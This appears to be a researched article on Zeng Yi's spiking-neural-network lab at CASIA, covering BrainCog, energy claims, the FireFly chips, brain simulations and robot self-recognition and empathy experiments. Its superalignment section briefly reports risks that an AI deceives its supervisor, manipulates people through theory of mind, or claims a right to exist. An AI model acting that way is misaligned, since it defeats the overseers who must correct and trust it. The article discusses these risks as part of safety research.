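# Zeng Yi's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

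## The lab, its director and the networks it studies

The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab is a research group that the computer scientist Zeng Yi built at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute in Beijing. Its members simulate parts of animal brains and build artificial intelligence using neural networks whose units signal in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They release the software for both as an open-source platform, BrainCog. Outside the field, Zeng is better known for his governance work. He led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles and has advised United Nations bodies on AI.

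BrainCog's *Research Topics*, a page on the lab's website, lists moral and ethical AI as a research interest alongside brain simulation and robotics. The stated long-term goal is to develop artificial brains for "brain-inspired conscious living becomings" that would share a society with humans. A second project, BORN, combines BrainCog's components into what the lab hopes will become a general-purpose AI and a moral member of that society. BORN's more ordinary near-term goal is a spiking system that learns by itself and coordinates several cognitive functions to solve complex problems. Neither project's long-term goal has been achieved, but these goals help explain why an engineering group studies whether robots can recognise themselves in a mirror.

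### Origins, staff and money

Work on BrainCog began around 2013. The BrainCog home page lists a *China Science Daily* article of 28 July 2022 whose headline calls the platform "a nine-year effort", and the oldest press coverage listed there dates from May 2014. In April 2015 CASIA launched a joint laboratory for data-intensive neuroscience with EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Later that month *China Science Daily* covered a CASIA strategic project on brain-inspired intelligence. The whole institute was evidently moving in this direction, and Zeng's group developed as part of that move. It is less clear when the group took its present name.

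The Chinese state funded BrainCog through the National Key Research and Development Program and the Academy's Strategic Priority Research Program.

Zeng worked on information retrieval before he turned to the brain. His publication list, BrainCog's *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, includes 2010 papers on searching the life-science literature, one of which used ideas from human memory to refine the results. That background shows in Linked Brain Data, another of the lab's projects. Anyone who wants to simulate a brain region needs to know what connects to what, and that information is scattered across many papers. The project's software searches sources such as the abstracts and papers in PubMed, the biomedical literature database, for statements about the brain and stores each as a "triple", meaning two things and the relation between them. The lab counts more than five million triples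 so far.

*Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the platform, gives the best picture of the staff. Eighteen of its nineteen authors gave CASIA's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence as their main address, and Zeng listed it along with three others. Nine of the eighteen also belonged to schools of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably because many of them were graduate students. An older BrainCog page, *Yi Zeng*, lists him as deputy director of the same research centre and doesn't mention a lab, so the lab most likely began as his group within the centre.

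### Zeng's other organisations

Zeng has founded or directed several organisations, and their work is easy to confuse. Two are part of CASIA: the lab, which he directs according to BrainCog's current *Yi Zeng* page, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, of which he is founding director.

RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a biography from a British research programme on responsible AI, lists three more posts: founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), and director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems far more capable than people in line with human intentions. None of these organisations is the brain-inspired lab under another name. Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*, a speaker biography, lists the lab, the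 CASIA ethics centre, the Center for Long-term AI and Beijing-AISI as four separate posts.

Founding dates and sponsors are harder to find. Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory existed by 26 April 2025, the date of SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile on the Singapore Conference on AI website. The biographies place the lab and the ethics centre under CASIA but give no parent body or funder for the other three.

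Older biographies add to the confusion by listing two more ethics centres with similar names. Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng* lists him as co-director of a China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance and founding director of a Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. The second belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

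### The move to Renmin University

Zeng's title changed in the first half of 2026. When he lectured at Peking University on 5 November 2025, his hosts introduced him in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* as a CASIA researcher and dean of Beijing-AISI. The *People's Daily* used the same two titles on 9 January 2026, when it printed Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to superintelligent AI.

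By 4 July 2026, Zeng had a new post as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence of Renmin University of China. The news site Guancha gave him that title, and still listed him as dean of Beijing-AISI, in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), its report on his remarks that day at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. The headline quotes his warning that AI could replace humans and drive them extinct. Xing Bin's *乌镇声音｜曾毅* (2026), an interview that Guangming Online published on 5 November, also mentions the chair.

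It is not established whether Zeng has left CASIA. He has held posts at several institutions at once for years, so a chair at one does not rule out a post at another. There is one hint that colleagues may have moved with him. Lu Enmeng, who gave CASIA as an affiliation on the 2022 BrainCog paper, is listed with Zeng in the writing group of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report that Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The group is listed under the Gaoling School and Beijing-AISI, and CASIA is not among the contributing organisations. But that heading covers five people and two institutions, so Lu may belong to Beijing-AISI alone, and a neuroscience lab would be unlikely to appear in a report on AI governance anyway. It is also not established who leads the lab now or whether it continues. The web page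 that names Zeng as its director is undated.

### Spiking neurons

Today's leading AI models are conventional neural networks. A unit in such a network takes in numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on another number. A unit in a spiking neural network instead builds up charge over time until it has enough to emit a single pulse, called a spike, and then starts again. Every spike is the same size, so a unit can convey information only by how often and when it fires.

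Zeng and colleagues argue that spiking networks are more biologically realistic, easier to interpret in biological terms and more energy-efficient than conventional ones. A neuron that does not fire sends no signal, so a chip designed for spikes can save energy by skipping the work. An ordinary graphics processor mostly cannot, so the saving depends on the hardware. Zeng also has a more philosophical reason for using spiking networks. In his interview with Yenching Academy, he described current AI as an effective information-processing tool without genuine understanding, and he advised students to start from the ground up, for instance by simulating a single neuron.

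The single neuron that matters most here is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −V + I

V is the neuron's membrane potential, the voltage it has built up so far, and I is the input from other neurons. The time constant τ (tau) sets how slowly V responds. The input pushes V up, while the leak term, −V, pulls it back towards zero more strongly as V rises. Under a rule separate from the equation, the neuron spikes when V reaches a threshold, and V then resets, here to zero.

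A computer approximates this equation in small time steps. With τ = 2, a threshold of 1 and time steps of one, each step adds half the difference between I and V to V. With a steady input of 1.5, V rises from 0 to 0.75 and then to 1.125, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets every second step. The exact solution puts the first spike at about 2.2 time units, so the coarse steps are slightly off. With an input of 1.1, V rises through 0.55, 0.825 and 0.9625 to 1.03, and the neuron fires every fourth step. With an input of 0.9, V rises through 0.45, 0.675 and 0.7875 towards 0.9, where the leak cancels the input, so it never reaches the threshold and the neuron never fires.

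The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing. Suppose the input is a pulse of 1.5 lasting one step. Two pulses in a row raise V to 0.75 and then 1.125, and the neuron fires. If a silent step separates them, V falls from 0.75 to 0.375 before the second pulse raises it to 0.94, which is too low for the neuron to fire, even though the total input is the same. Without the leak, V would accumulate, and any steady input, however weak, would eventually make the neuron fire.

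An image or sensor reading must be converted into spikes before such a network can use it. In rate coding, the software compares a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a new random number at each step and emits a spike if the brightness is higher, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 fires in about 80% of steps. In temporal coding, each input fires once, and stronger inputs fire earlier. Over ten steps, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 fires at step 2 and one with a brightness of 0.3 fires at step 7.

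### How the connections learn

A network learns by changing the weights of its connections. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a rule for doing this that neuroscientists took from real synapses, and it uses only the firing times of the two neurons that a connection joins. Let Δt be the time at which the receiving neuron fired minus the time at which the sending neuron fired. Each pair of spikes then changes the weight by

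W(Δt) = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

W(Δt) = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

and the total change is the sum over all pairs. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and the two time constants set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. If the sender fired first, it may have helped to cause the receiver's spike, and the connection gets stronger. If it fired afterwards it cannot have helped, and the connection gets weaker. To put illustrative numbers on it, let both sizes be 0.1 and both time constants 20 milliseconds. A sender that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver gains about 0.061, one that fires 10 milliseconds after it loses the same amount, and one that fires 40 milliseconds before gains only 0.014.

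STDP does not depend on whether the network did anything useful. It picks up regularities in the input, which is fine for grouping similar images, but a robot that chooses between actions has to learn which choices led to a reward. That reward usually comes long after the spikes that produced it.

Reward-modulated STDP gets round the delay with a temporary record at each connection, the eligibility trace e. The STDP change goes into the trace instead of the weight, and the trace then fades:

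Δe = −e/τₑ + Δw(STDP)

A reward r converts what remains of the trace into a lasting change of weight. Suppose a pair of spikes adds 0.06 to the trace and τₑ is 5 steps. The trace decays to 0.048 after one step and 0.038 after two. A reward of 1 would then strengthen the connection by 0.038, and a reward of −1 would weaken it by the same amount. Connections that were not recently active have no trace, so their weights do not change.

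The usual formula for that last step is Δw = r × e. Zeng and colleagues print Δw = r × Δe, which cannot be quite what they mean if Δe is the change defined in the line before. The trace only shrinks between spikes, so Δe would be negative then, and a reward would weaken the connections that led to it. Their description of the trace as a store of temporary information fits the usual formula.

Spiking networks can be trained with biological rules of this kind or with two other methods that draw much more on mainstream AI. Conventional networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error. This doesn't work directly with spikes, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on a spike but, at the threshold, makes it appear or vanish all at once. The surrogate-gradient method treats that jump as a smooth slope during training.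 Conversion avoids the problem by training a conventional network first and then translating it into spiking form. BrainCog supports all three approaches, so a "brain-inspired" network built with it may have spiking neurons but not have learned by a biological rule. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that earlier frameworks built around shallow networks and biological learning rules performed much worse than conventional deep networks, and they credit surrogate gradients and conversion with the progress that deep spiking networks have made in vision and speech recognition.

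The evidence of what the lab has done with these tools comes from software benchmarks, simulations, and experiments on robots, software agents and language models. The evidence of Zeng's governance work comes from documents. Most of the technical results are from the lab's own papers, so the report that a system works usually comes from the people who built it.

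## BrainCog: benchmark tests and brain simulations

BrainCog runs on top of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for conventional deep learning, and its users assemble models from interchangeable parts. They start by choosing a type of neuron, which can be the leaky integrate-and-fire unit or something closer to biology, such as a simplified Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, whose equations track the sodium and potassium ions that cross a cell's membrane. They then choose an encoding that turns the input into spikes and a rule by which the connections learn. To make the model resemble a brain, they can add modules for regions such as the hippocampus and the thalamus. Finally, they connect the model to a task.

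The lab's model for playing Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, shows how the parts fit together. A prefrontal cortex module sends signals to the basal ganglia, which favour one action and suppress its competitors, and the thalamus passes the choice to the premotor cortex. Reward-modulated STDP adjusts the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the basal ganglia. Zeng and colleagues report that the model played about as well as a human and got through the pipes on its first try, but they give no human score. It did about equally well with either of the neuron types above. When they removed the sodium channels from the Hodgkin-Huxley version, the neurons' voltage decayed and the model failed to learn the game. An earlier version of the circuit also steered a drone around obstacles.

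The lab built BrainCog because its members thought that no existing tool served both brain simulation and AI well. NEST can simulate very large networks, but biologically oriented tools like it had struggled with complex AI tasks. SpikingJelly trains deep spiking networks that score well, but it borrows little from the brain besides spikes. *SPAIC* (2022), which introduced a rival framework, makes the similar criticism that SpikingJelly had no mechanism for synaptic plasticity, the family of rules that includes STDP. An outside review, *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), also sorts the software into brain simulators and deep-learning frameworks, which supports the lab's view that there was a gap.

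BrainCog contains both models for benchmark tests and brain simulations, but rarely combines the two approaches in one model. Its best image classifiers learn through surrogate gradients, while its brain simulations use STDP or do not learn at all. One exception is a demonstration for BORN in which a surrogate-trained network recognises the emotion in a picture and STDP-trained networks compose a tune for a robot to play on the piano.

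### Getting an error signal through a spike

Spikes defeat backpropagation because of one term in the product it uses to work out how the error L depends on a weight w:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂V × ∂V/∂w

Here V is the membrane potential, and s is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it does not. The middle term, ∂s/∂V, is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so the whole product is zero away from the threshold.

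A surrogate gradient replaces only this middle term, so the network still runs on all-or-nothing spikes. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an input of 1 arrives through a weight of 0.9. V is then 0.9, and the neuron does not fire when it should. Suppose also that ∂L/∂s is −1, which means a spike would reduce the error. The true derivative is zero, so it would leave the weight unchanged. A triangular surrogate, 1 − |V − 1|, gives a slope of 0.9 and a gradient of −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.18 to 1.08, and the same input now makes the neuron fire.

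Shen, Zhao and Zeng (2021), in *Backpropagation with Biologically Plausible Spatio-Temporal Adjustment For Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, made two changes to this method. Ordinary surrogates repeatedly include silent neurons in the corrections, which gives early spikes too much influence. The first change passes corrections only through neurons that fired at that moment, with a slope of 1/V. The reset after each spike also stops the error from reaching anything earlier, so the second change adds a side path that carries part of the error back across the reset.

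The changes helped most when the network ran for only a few time steps. On DVS-Gesture, a set of recordings of 11 hand gestures, the new method scored 96.18% with four time steps, against 73.96% for a 2018 surrogate method. With 16 steps, the scores were 98.26% and 93.92%.

### Image tests

The final version of the BrainCog paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2023, according to the BrainCog site's publication list, and its benchmark results are now mostly of historical interest. The training method just described scored 92.33% on CIFAR10, a test of small colour photographs in ten classes, against 89.49% for the 2018 method. On DVS-CIFAR10, which converts such pictures into a stream of brightness changes, it scored 77.76% against 71.40%. Both baselines are spiking networks, so the results show progress among spiking networks, not an advantage over conventional ones. The 2021 study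 also gives slightly different scores for the new method on the same two tests, 92.15% and 78.95%, so a difference of a point or so means little.

The lab also trained a network with STDP and no labels. Because STDP uses only local information, some neurons can fire constantly, and several can learn the same feature. The lab added a filter on each neuron's input, a threshold that adjusts to balance firing rates, and inhibitory connections that push neurons in a layer to learn different features. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 95% for an earlier STDP network.

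It beat a conventional network of similar structure when trained on few images, scoring 81.45% against 79.77% with 200 images and 51.45% against 47.12% with ten. This fits the idea that brain-like rules let a network learn from less data, but the evidence is thin because Zeng and colleagues report only one figure per setting, with no error range, and the ten-image scores depend heavily on which images are used.

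Most spiking networks copy the layout of conventional deep learning networks, in which signals flow mainly forward from layer to layer. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected in *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks* that this ignores the different types of neuron and the circuits they form in real brains. Their method, NeuEvo, evolves a mixture of circuit types and builds spiking networks from it. According to a Chinese Academy of Sciences press item, NeuEvo improved image classification and, when combined with deep reinforcement learning, performed comparably to conventional networks.

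The lab has been most critical of its own work in its more recent research on image tests. In *STEP*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained eight spiking versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, under shared settings. The models scored about 95 to 96% on CIFAR10, and two of them reached about 74% on ImageNet, a much larger test with 1,000 classes.

The researchers then tested how much individual components contributed to the models' accuracy. In three spiking models, they froze at random values the weights that control attention, the distinctive transformer component that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others. Two lost less than 0.35 points on CIFAR10 and the third improved slightly, while a conventional transformer lost 2.4 points. Removing convolutional layers at the front, a component taken from older image networks,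 reduced accuracy far more. One model fell from 95.12% with four such layers to 78.21% with one. The same model scored 95.12% when it received the image as plain numbers at every time step, but only 82.83% when rate coding first turned the image into spikes. The high scores therefore owe much to the convolutional layers and to inputs that are not spikes.

### Energy: measured or calculated?

The BrainCog paper reported that the lab's spiking networks use 26.6 to 35.1 times less energy than conventional networks with the same structure. Shen and colleagues calculated this in the 2021 study rather than measuring it. They ran their experiments on an ordinary Nvidia graphics processor and multiplied the number of operations by an assumed amount of energy for each. The estimate is lower for spiking networks because they only have to add a connection's weight when a spike arrives, while conventional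 networks mostly multiply and add.

The published ratios imply that one multiply-add uses about 46 times as much energy as one addition. For MNIST, 8.2% of neurons fired in each of 16 steps, and 46 ÷ (0.082 × 16) gives the reported 35-fold saving. But the calculation compares floating-point multiply-adds with integer additions, which use much less energy. In its 2025 study, the lab assumed 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-add and 0.9 for an addition, a factor of only about five. With those values, the MNIST saving drops from 35.1-fold to about 3.9-fold, and the CIFAR10 saving from 26.6-fold to about 3.0-fold. The new training method did roughly halve the firing rate compared with the 2018 method, and that improvement does not depend on the assumed energy values.

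Members of the lab later criticised this style of comparison. In *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the conventional networks in such comparisons have not been optimised, whereas engineers routinely quantise them by rounding their numbers to a few bits. They argued that a spiking network that runs for T steps is comparable to a conventional network whose units pass on T-bit numbers.

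An outside group, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), set a harder test in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They noted that a T-step spiking network using rate coding should be compared with a non-spiking network that uses only log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. Over 16 steps, for example, a neuron can fire 0 to 16 times, and five bits are enough to represent those 17 values. Once they also counted the energy used to move data, spiking networks had a real advantage only under particular operating conditions.

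The 2025 study reached a similar result for a transformer with about 30 million parameters. It estimated the following energy use in millijoules:

| Network | Arithmetic | Memory access | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional, full precision | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Conventional, quantised | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking network does less arithmetic but has to read and write every neuron's membrane potential at each step. It uses about 40% as much energy as the full-precision network and 4% more than the quantised one. These figures are also calculated, and the 4% difference could easily reverse on a real chip. A claim of a 30-fold saving is much harder to defend.

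### The FireFly chips

The lab has also designed hardware for spiking networks, called FireFly. It uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The first version, described in *FireFly* (2023), ran on small commercial boards and was a step towards designing BrainCog's software and hardware together. In *FireFly v2*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) doubled the throughput and added support for the non-spiking operations in modern spiking networks.

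Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FireFly-P*, built a version that keeps learning while it runs. After each step it changes the weight between a sending neuron j and a receiving neuron i by

Δw = αSⱼSᵢ + βSⱼ + γSᵢ + δ

where Sⱼ and Sᵢ are fading records of how recently each neuron fired. An evolutionary search finds the four coefficients in advance. The weights themselves start at zero, and the rule builds them up during operation. In a physics simulator, the researchers trained a four-legged robot to move in 8 directions and tested it on 72 new ones. The learning controller adapted faster and did better than spiking networks with directly trained weights. They did not report a comparison with a conventional controller.

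The chip takes 8 microseconds to respond and update its weights, and it draws 0.713 watts, or about 6 microjoules per cycle. As with the first FireFly, the power figure comes from the design software's report, not a meter. The chip scored 97.5% on MNIST, compared with 95.7% for the best earlier hardware in the comparison. The January 2026 paper still lists the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at CASIA as an affiliation, so the group was publishing under that name shortly before Zeng's title changed.

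### Brain simulations

The lab checked some of its simulations against findings from biology. One models how a fruit fly decides when its cues conflict. In training, the model learned that an upright green T was safe and that an inverted blue T brought punishment. The researchers then swapped the colours, so it had to choose between an inverted green T and an upright blue one, and varied the strength of the colour. They scored its preference over 500 steps as the time spent approaching minus the time spent avoiding, divided by the total.

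A circuit with the fly's dopamine loop amplified small differences between the cues and switched sharply from one choice to the other, so its preference followed an S-shaped curve. A simpler circuit without the loop wavered, and its preference changed in a straight line. Zeng and colleagues report that the first result agrees with experiments on real flies, though the agreement is only in the shape of the curve. This is still the most informative of the simulations, because comparing the two circuits ties the behaviour to a particular mechanism.

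The lab used a model of the prefrontal cortex to test whether human neurons are better than rodent neurons at holding an image in memory. It built a six-layer column of cortex with rodent neurons, then replaced their electrical properties with values from human cells in the Allen Institute's database and kept the wiring the same. The human version reproduced the image more accurately and completely. Human neurons have a lower membrane capacitance, so they need less charge to reach the firing threshold, and the lab says the resulting gain in efficiency is consistent with biological experiments. The model shows that single-cell differences could improve memory, but it can't establish that they explain human memory, because real human and rodent brains also differ in their wiring.

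Another model memorises sequences of symbols. As background noise increased, it recalled the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle, an apparently unplanned similarity to human memory.

The lab showed only that its largest simulations run. Its mouse brain model has 213 regions but just 80,620 neurons, roughly a thousandth of the real number, and in the published demonstration they fire without any input. The macaque model has 383 regions, 1.3 trillion connections and 1.21 billion neurons, about a fifth of the real number. The human model has 246 regions and more connections than the macaque model, 2.5 trillion, but fewer neurons, 0.86 billion, which is a hundredth of the real number.

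The human model also lacks information about the direction of connections between brain regions. No map of the human brain provided this when the lab built the model, so every link runs both ways, and signals can travel back along routes that may be one-way in a real brain. Zeng and colleagues do not report that any of the three whole-brain models performs a task or reproduces recorded brain activity. They conclude that the framework can run on large computer clusters, and the evidence supports that.

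### Other frameworks and larger models

BrainCog is missing from four of the available comparisons of spiking frameworks by outside researchers. Its absence from the one in *SPAIC* is unsurprising, since the two came out at about the same time. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) compared the training speed of snnTorch, SpikingJelly, Norse and BrainPy, and *Spyx* (2024) compared a new library with snnTorch, SpikingJelly and mlGeNN. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) lists six frameworks in a table, including SpikingJelly but not BrainCog. These omissions suggest that BrainCog is not a default choice for training spiking networks, though most of the comparisons concern speed and none covers its brain-region modules. FireFly builds on BrainCog and the 2025 transformer benchmark supports it, but both are the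 lab's own projects. It is not established how widely other groups use BrainCog.

The tasks are small by the standards of conventional AI. The lab's reproductions of spiking transformers reached about 74% accuracy on ImageNet, while conventional networks passed 90% in 2021 with much larger models and extra training data. None of the BrainCog results comes near the scale of today's leading conventional models, which write software and prove new theorems.

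A different group at CASIA developed the SpikingBrain large language models. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Zeng is not an author. The corresponding authors are Guoqi Li and Bo Xu, who has written earlier papers with Zeng.

The group built these models by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an open conventional language model, and training the result on about 150 billion more tokens (pieces of text), roughly 2% of the data needed to train from scratch. It reports performance comparable to open conventional models. The neurons are much simpler than BrainCog's. They have no leak, and each converts its value into a spike count in a single step. A graphics processor handles these counts as ordinary integers, and only specialised hardware would expand them into actual spikes.

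The smaller model starts answering more than 100 times faster on inputs of four million tokens, but that gain comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation. The follow-up, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), describes the first version's 40-fold energy saving as theoretical, which is also the weakness of the energy saving in the BrainCog paper.

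## Experiments on self-recognition, understanding others and moral behaviour

The lab copies the brain partly to make AI behave morally, as well as to improve benchmark scores and save energy. Zeng believes that an AI will behave morally of its own accord only if it has a sense of self, can see things from another's point of view and can share another's feelings. The lab has tried to build simple versions of each ability in robots and simulated agents.

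### Why rules might not be enough

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Developers now train models partly on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, but this method fails once people can no longer judge the answers. Weaker AI systems could help supervise stronger ones, but a stronger system might learn to deceive its supervisor. Zeng and colleagues also object to relying on rules alone, because an AI that obeys rules without understanding their purpose can fail, perhaps catastrophically, in situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

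Zeng and colleagues therefore want to add what they call intrinsic alignment. An AI with a model of itself would learn what its actions cause and what harms it. With theory of mind, the ability to infer what others see, believe or intend, it could work out what the same events mean for someone else. Affective empathy, in which another's distress triggers a similar response in the observer, would give it a reason to help. They expect moral intuition and then moral reasoning to develop from this combination, much as human morality may have grown out of mammals' care for their young. They want developers to start now, while people can still control AI, and compare the process to teaching a child.

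Zeng's view that today's AI lacks understanding rests on the philosophical premise that understanding requires thinking and that thinking requires a self. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept the practical claim that an AI taking account of others' welfare would handle cases the rules miss. Experiments can test the practical claim, at least on a small scale.

*Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the self into five levels, and most of the lab's experiments fit one of them.

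| Level | What the system should be able to do | Examples from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Perception and learning | Recognise its surroundings | A robot classified 40 objects by sight, sound and touch with 94% accuracy |
| 1. Bodily self | Know its own body and movements | Mirror test, rubber hand illusion |
| 2. Autonomous self | Explore and learn what its actions cause | Conditioned reflexes, drone flight |
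| 3. Social self | Infer others' beliefs and feelings | False-belief task, rescue tasks |
| 4. Conceptual self | Have an identity, values and a life story | None |

Zeng and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that an AI could use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate people, and they cite research in which language models already induced false beliefs in other agents. They also accept that an AI's own sense of justice might not match human priorities in a moral dilemma. Their plan therefore combines empathy with human oversight, including fixed red lines, final decisions by people and automated tools that look for misaligned values inside the model.

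The "co" in super co-alignment means that humans and AI would work out shared values together. Zeng and colleagues propose this because they expect a superintelligence to revise human-centred values and to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They admit that it would not guarantee harmony. It also makes oversight harder, because an overseer has to notice when an AI's values drift away from human ones while human values are also supposed to change, partly through contact with the AI. Zeng and colleagues give no test for telling a reasonable change of mind from successful manipulation.

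### Robots that recognise themselves

In the usual mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses its reflection to find the mark. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, made the task harder in one respect by putting three identical robots in front of a mirror and having them all move at random at the same time, so no robot could recognise its reflection by appearance.

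BrainCog's code documentation, *Mirror Test*, explains the method. During training, a robot moves its arm and watches the result, and STDP strengthens the connections between each movement and the motion it sees. In the test, the robot predicts how its next movement will look, compares the prediction with the three moving reflections, and identifies the one that matches as its own. Each robot found its reflection, and when the researchers shone a laser on one robot's head, it touched the right spot. The public code runs a simulated version in which movements contain no error, so it can require an exact match, while the physical robots had to allow for some error.

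The lab also tested a robot with a version of the rubber hand illusion. People who see a rubber hand touched in time with their own hidden hand can start to feel that the rubber one is theirs. The researchers shifted the robot's visible hand by an angle from the real hand's position, as measured by its joint sensors. At small angles the robot relied mainly on vision, and its estimate of its hand's position drifted further as the angle grew. At medium angles it relied mainly on its joint sensors and the drift levelled off. At large angles the drift fell to zero, and the robot no longer treated the visible hand as its own. Zeng and colleagues report that monkeys show a similar pattern.

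These abilities are useful because a robot has to know where its arm is and which moving things are part of it, but they are weak evidence of self-awareness. To pass the mirror test, the robot only has to compare a predicted movement with three observed ones, and a short program could do that without any concept of itself. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* (2010) similarly questioned whether an earlier robot that passed a mirror test with 70% accuracy was self-conscious.

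In the 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues write that telling self from other is not a simple classification problem in their system, because it depends on the robot's understanding of itself. But they offer no experiment in which a robot with that understanding would behave differently from one that only matches movements. The abstract of the 2018 paper makes a more cautious claim, that the model is a feasible foundation for robot self-recognition.

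### Predicting another agent's mistake

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test theory of mind in children. A child sees someone put a toy in one place, then sees it moved while that person is away. To predict where the person will look, the child has to set aside what it knows about the toy's new location. In 2020 the lab reported that a robot had passed a task of this kind. Its network represents the robot's own view and the other's view separately, and inhibitory neurons suppress the robot's own view so that the other's view determines the prediction.

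Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, used the same idea to prevent accidents. Three agents, a bystander and two pedestrians, cross a seven-by-seven grid to reach their goals. Walls hide part of the grid, so a pedestrian may step into the path of someone it can't see. The bystander works out what the second pedestrian can see and infers from that pedestrian's recent path whether it is reckless, experienced or cautious. It then predicts the pedestrian's next move and stops the pedestrian if it expects a collision.

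The researchers ran 100 random layouts for each type of pedestrian. Reckless and experienced pedestrians had clearly fewer collisions when the bystander had the theory-of-mind module. For cautious pedestrians, who were rarely in danger, the module made almost no difference.

Helping costs the bystander something. Each agent starts with 50 points and loses 3 per time step, 40 for a collision and 10 for helping. The bystander's average scores show how selectively it helped:

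| Bystander's model | Reckless pedestrian | Experienced pedestrian | Cautious pedestrian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 model | 35.93 | 37.28 | 37.76 |
| 2020 model | 36.00 | 36.18 | 36.26 |

If the differences come only from what the bystander loses by helping, the new model's bystander stepped in about 18 more times per 100 runs for a reckless pedestrian than for a cautious one. The older model, which assumes that everyone behaves as it does, helped all three types of pedestrian about equally often. The new model's improvement is limited to better identifying who needs help.

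We can learn much less about moral motivation from the experiment, because the network learned to predict danger but the researchers decided in advance what it would do about it. A fixed rule makes the bystander intervene whenever the prediction is "unsafe", and without the module nothing triggers that rule. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents faced only one kind of risk, one instance at a time, and hope to add harder moral choices. In *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), the AI Ethics and Governance Institute presented the study as an effort towards "Brain-inspired Ethical AI", though it supplies only the prediction part of such a system.

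In a later multi-agent study, agents predicted one another's actions, either from their own experience or by watching the others. They earned higher rewards than agents trained with standard multi-agent methods, in both cooperative and competitive tasks. The competitive result matters for the safety argument because it shows that theory of mind can also help an agent beat others, so how an agent uses it depends on the agent's goals. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) then extended the approach to a collective mind in *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation*.

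### Emotion and rescue

The lab proposes affective empathy as the source of better goals. In a 2022 model, an agent first learns to associate its own negative emotion with the outward behaviour that goes with it. When it later sees a peer behave that way, the same mirror neurons and emotion neurons become active, and the agent gives up its own task to help. In the lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng describes the altruistic behaviour achieved so far as "very initial".

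BORN's piano-playing robot matches its music to the emotion in a picture, which shows that BrainCog's components can work together on a task with several stages. The robot only has to label the picture and choose notes that suit the label, so its performance is not evidence that it feels anything.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment on altruism. The experiment is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent in a small grid world earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 points per step. It gets no reward for freeing a person from a vat and no penalty for breaking one. If the agent steps into a vat itself, it stays stuck until the episode ends.

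The agent uses that last rule to learn what being trapped means. The researchers give it imaginary goals by assigning random rewards to its possible actions in each situation. For each goal i, the agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of how much reward it could still collect, and updates it from its own experience. Someone stuck in a vat can reach very little, so the estimates for that position tend to be low whatever the goal. The agent then applies its own estimates to the other person.

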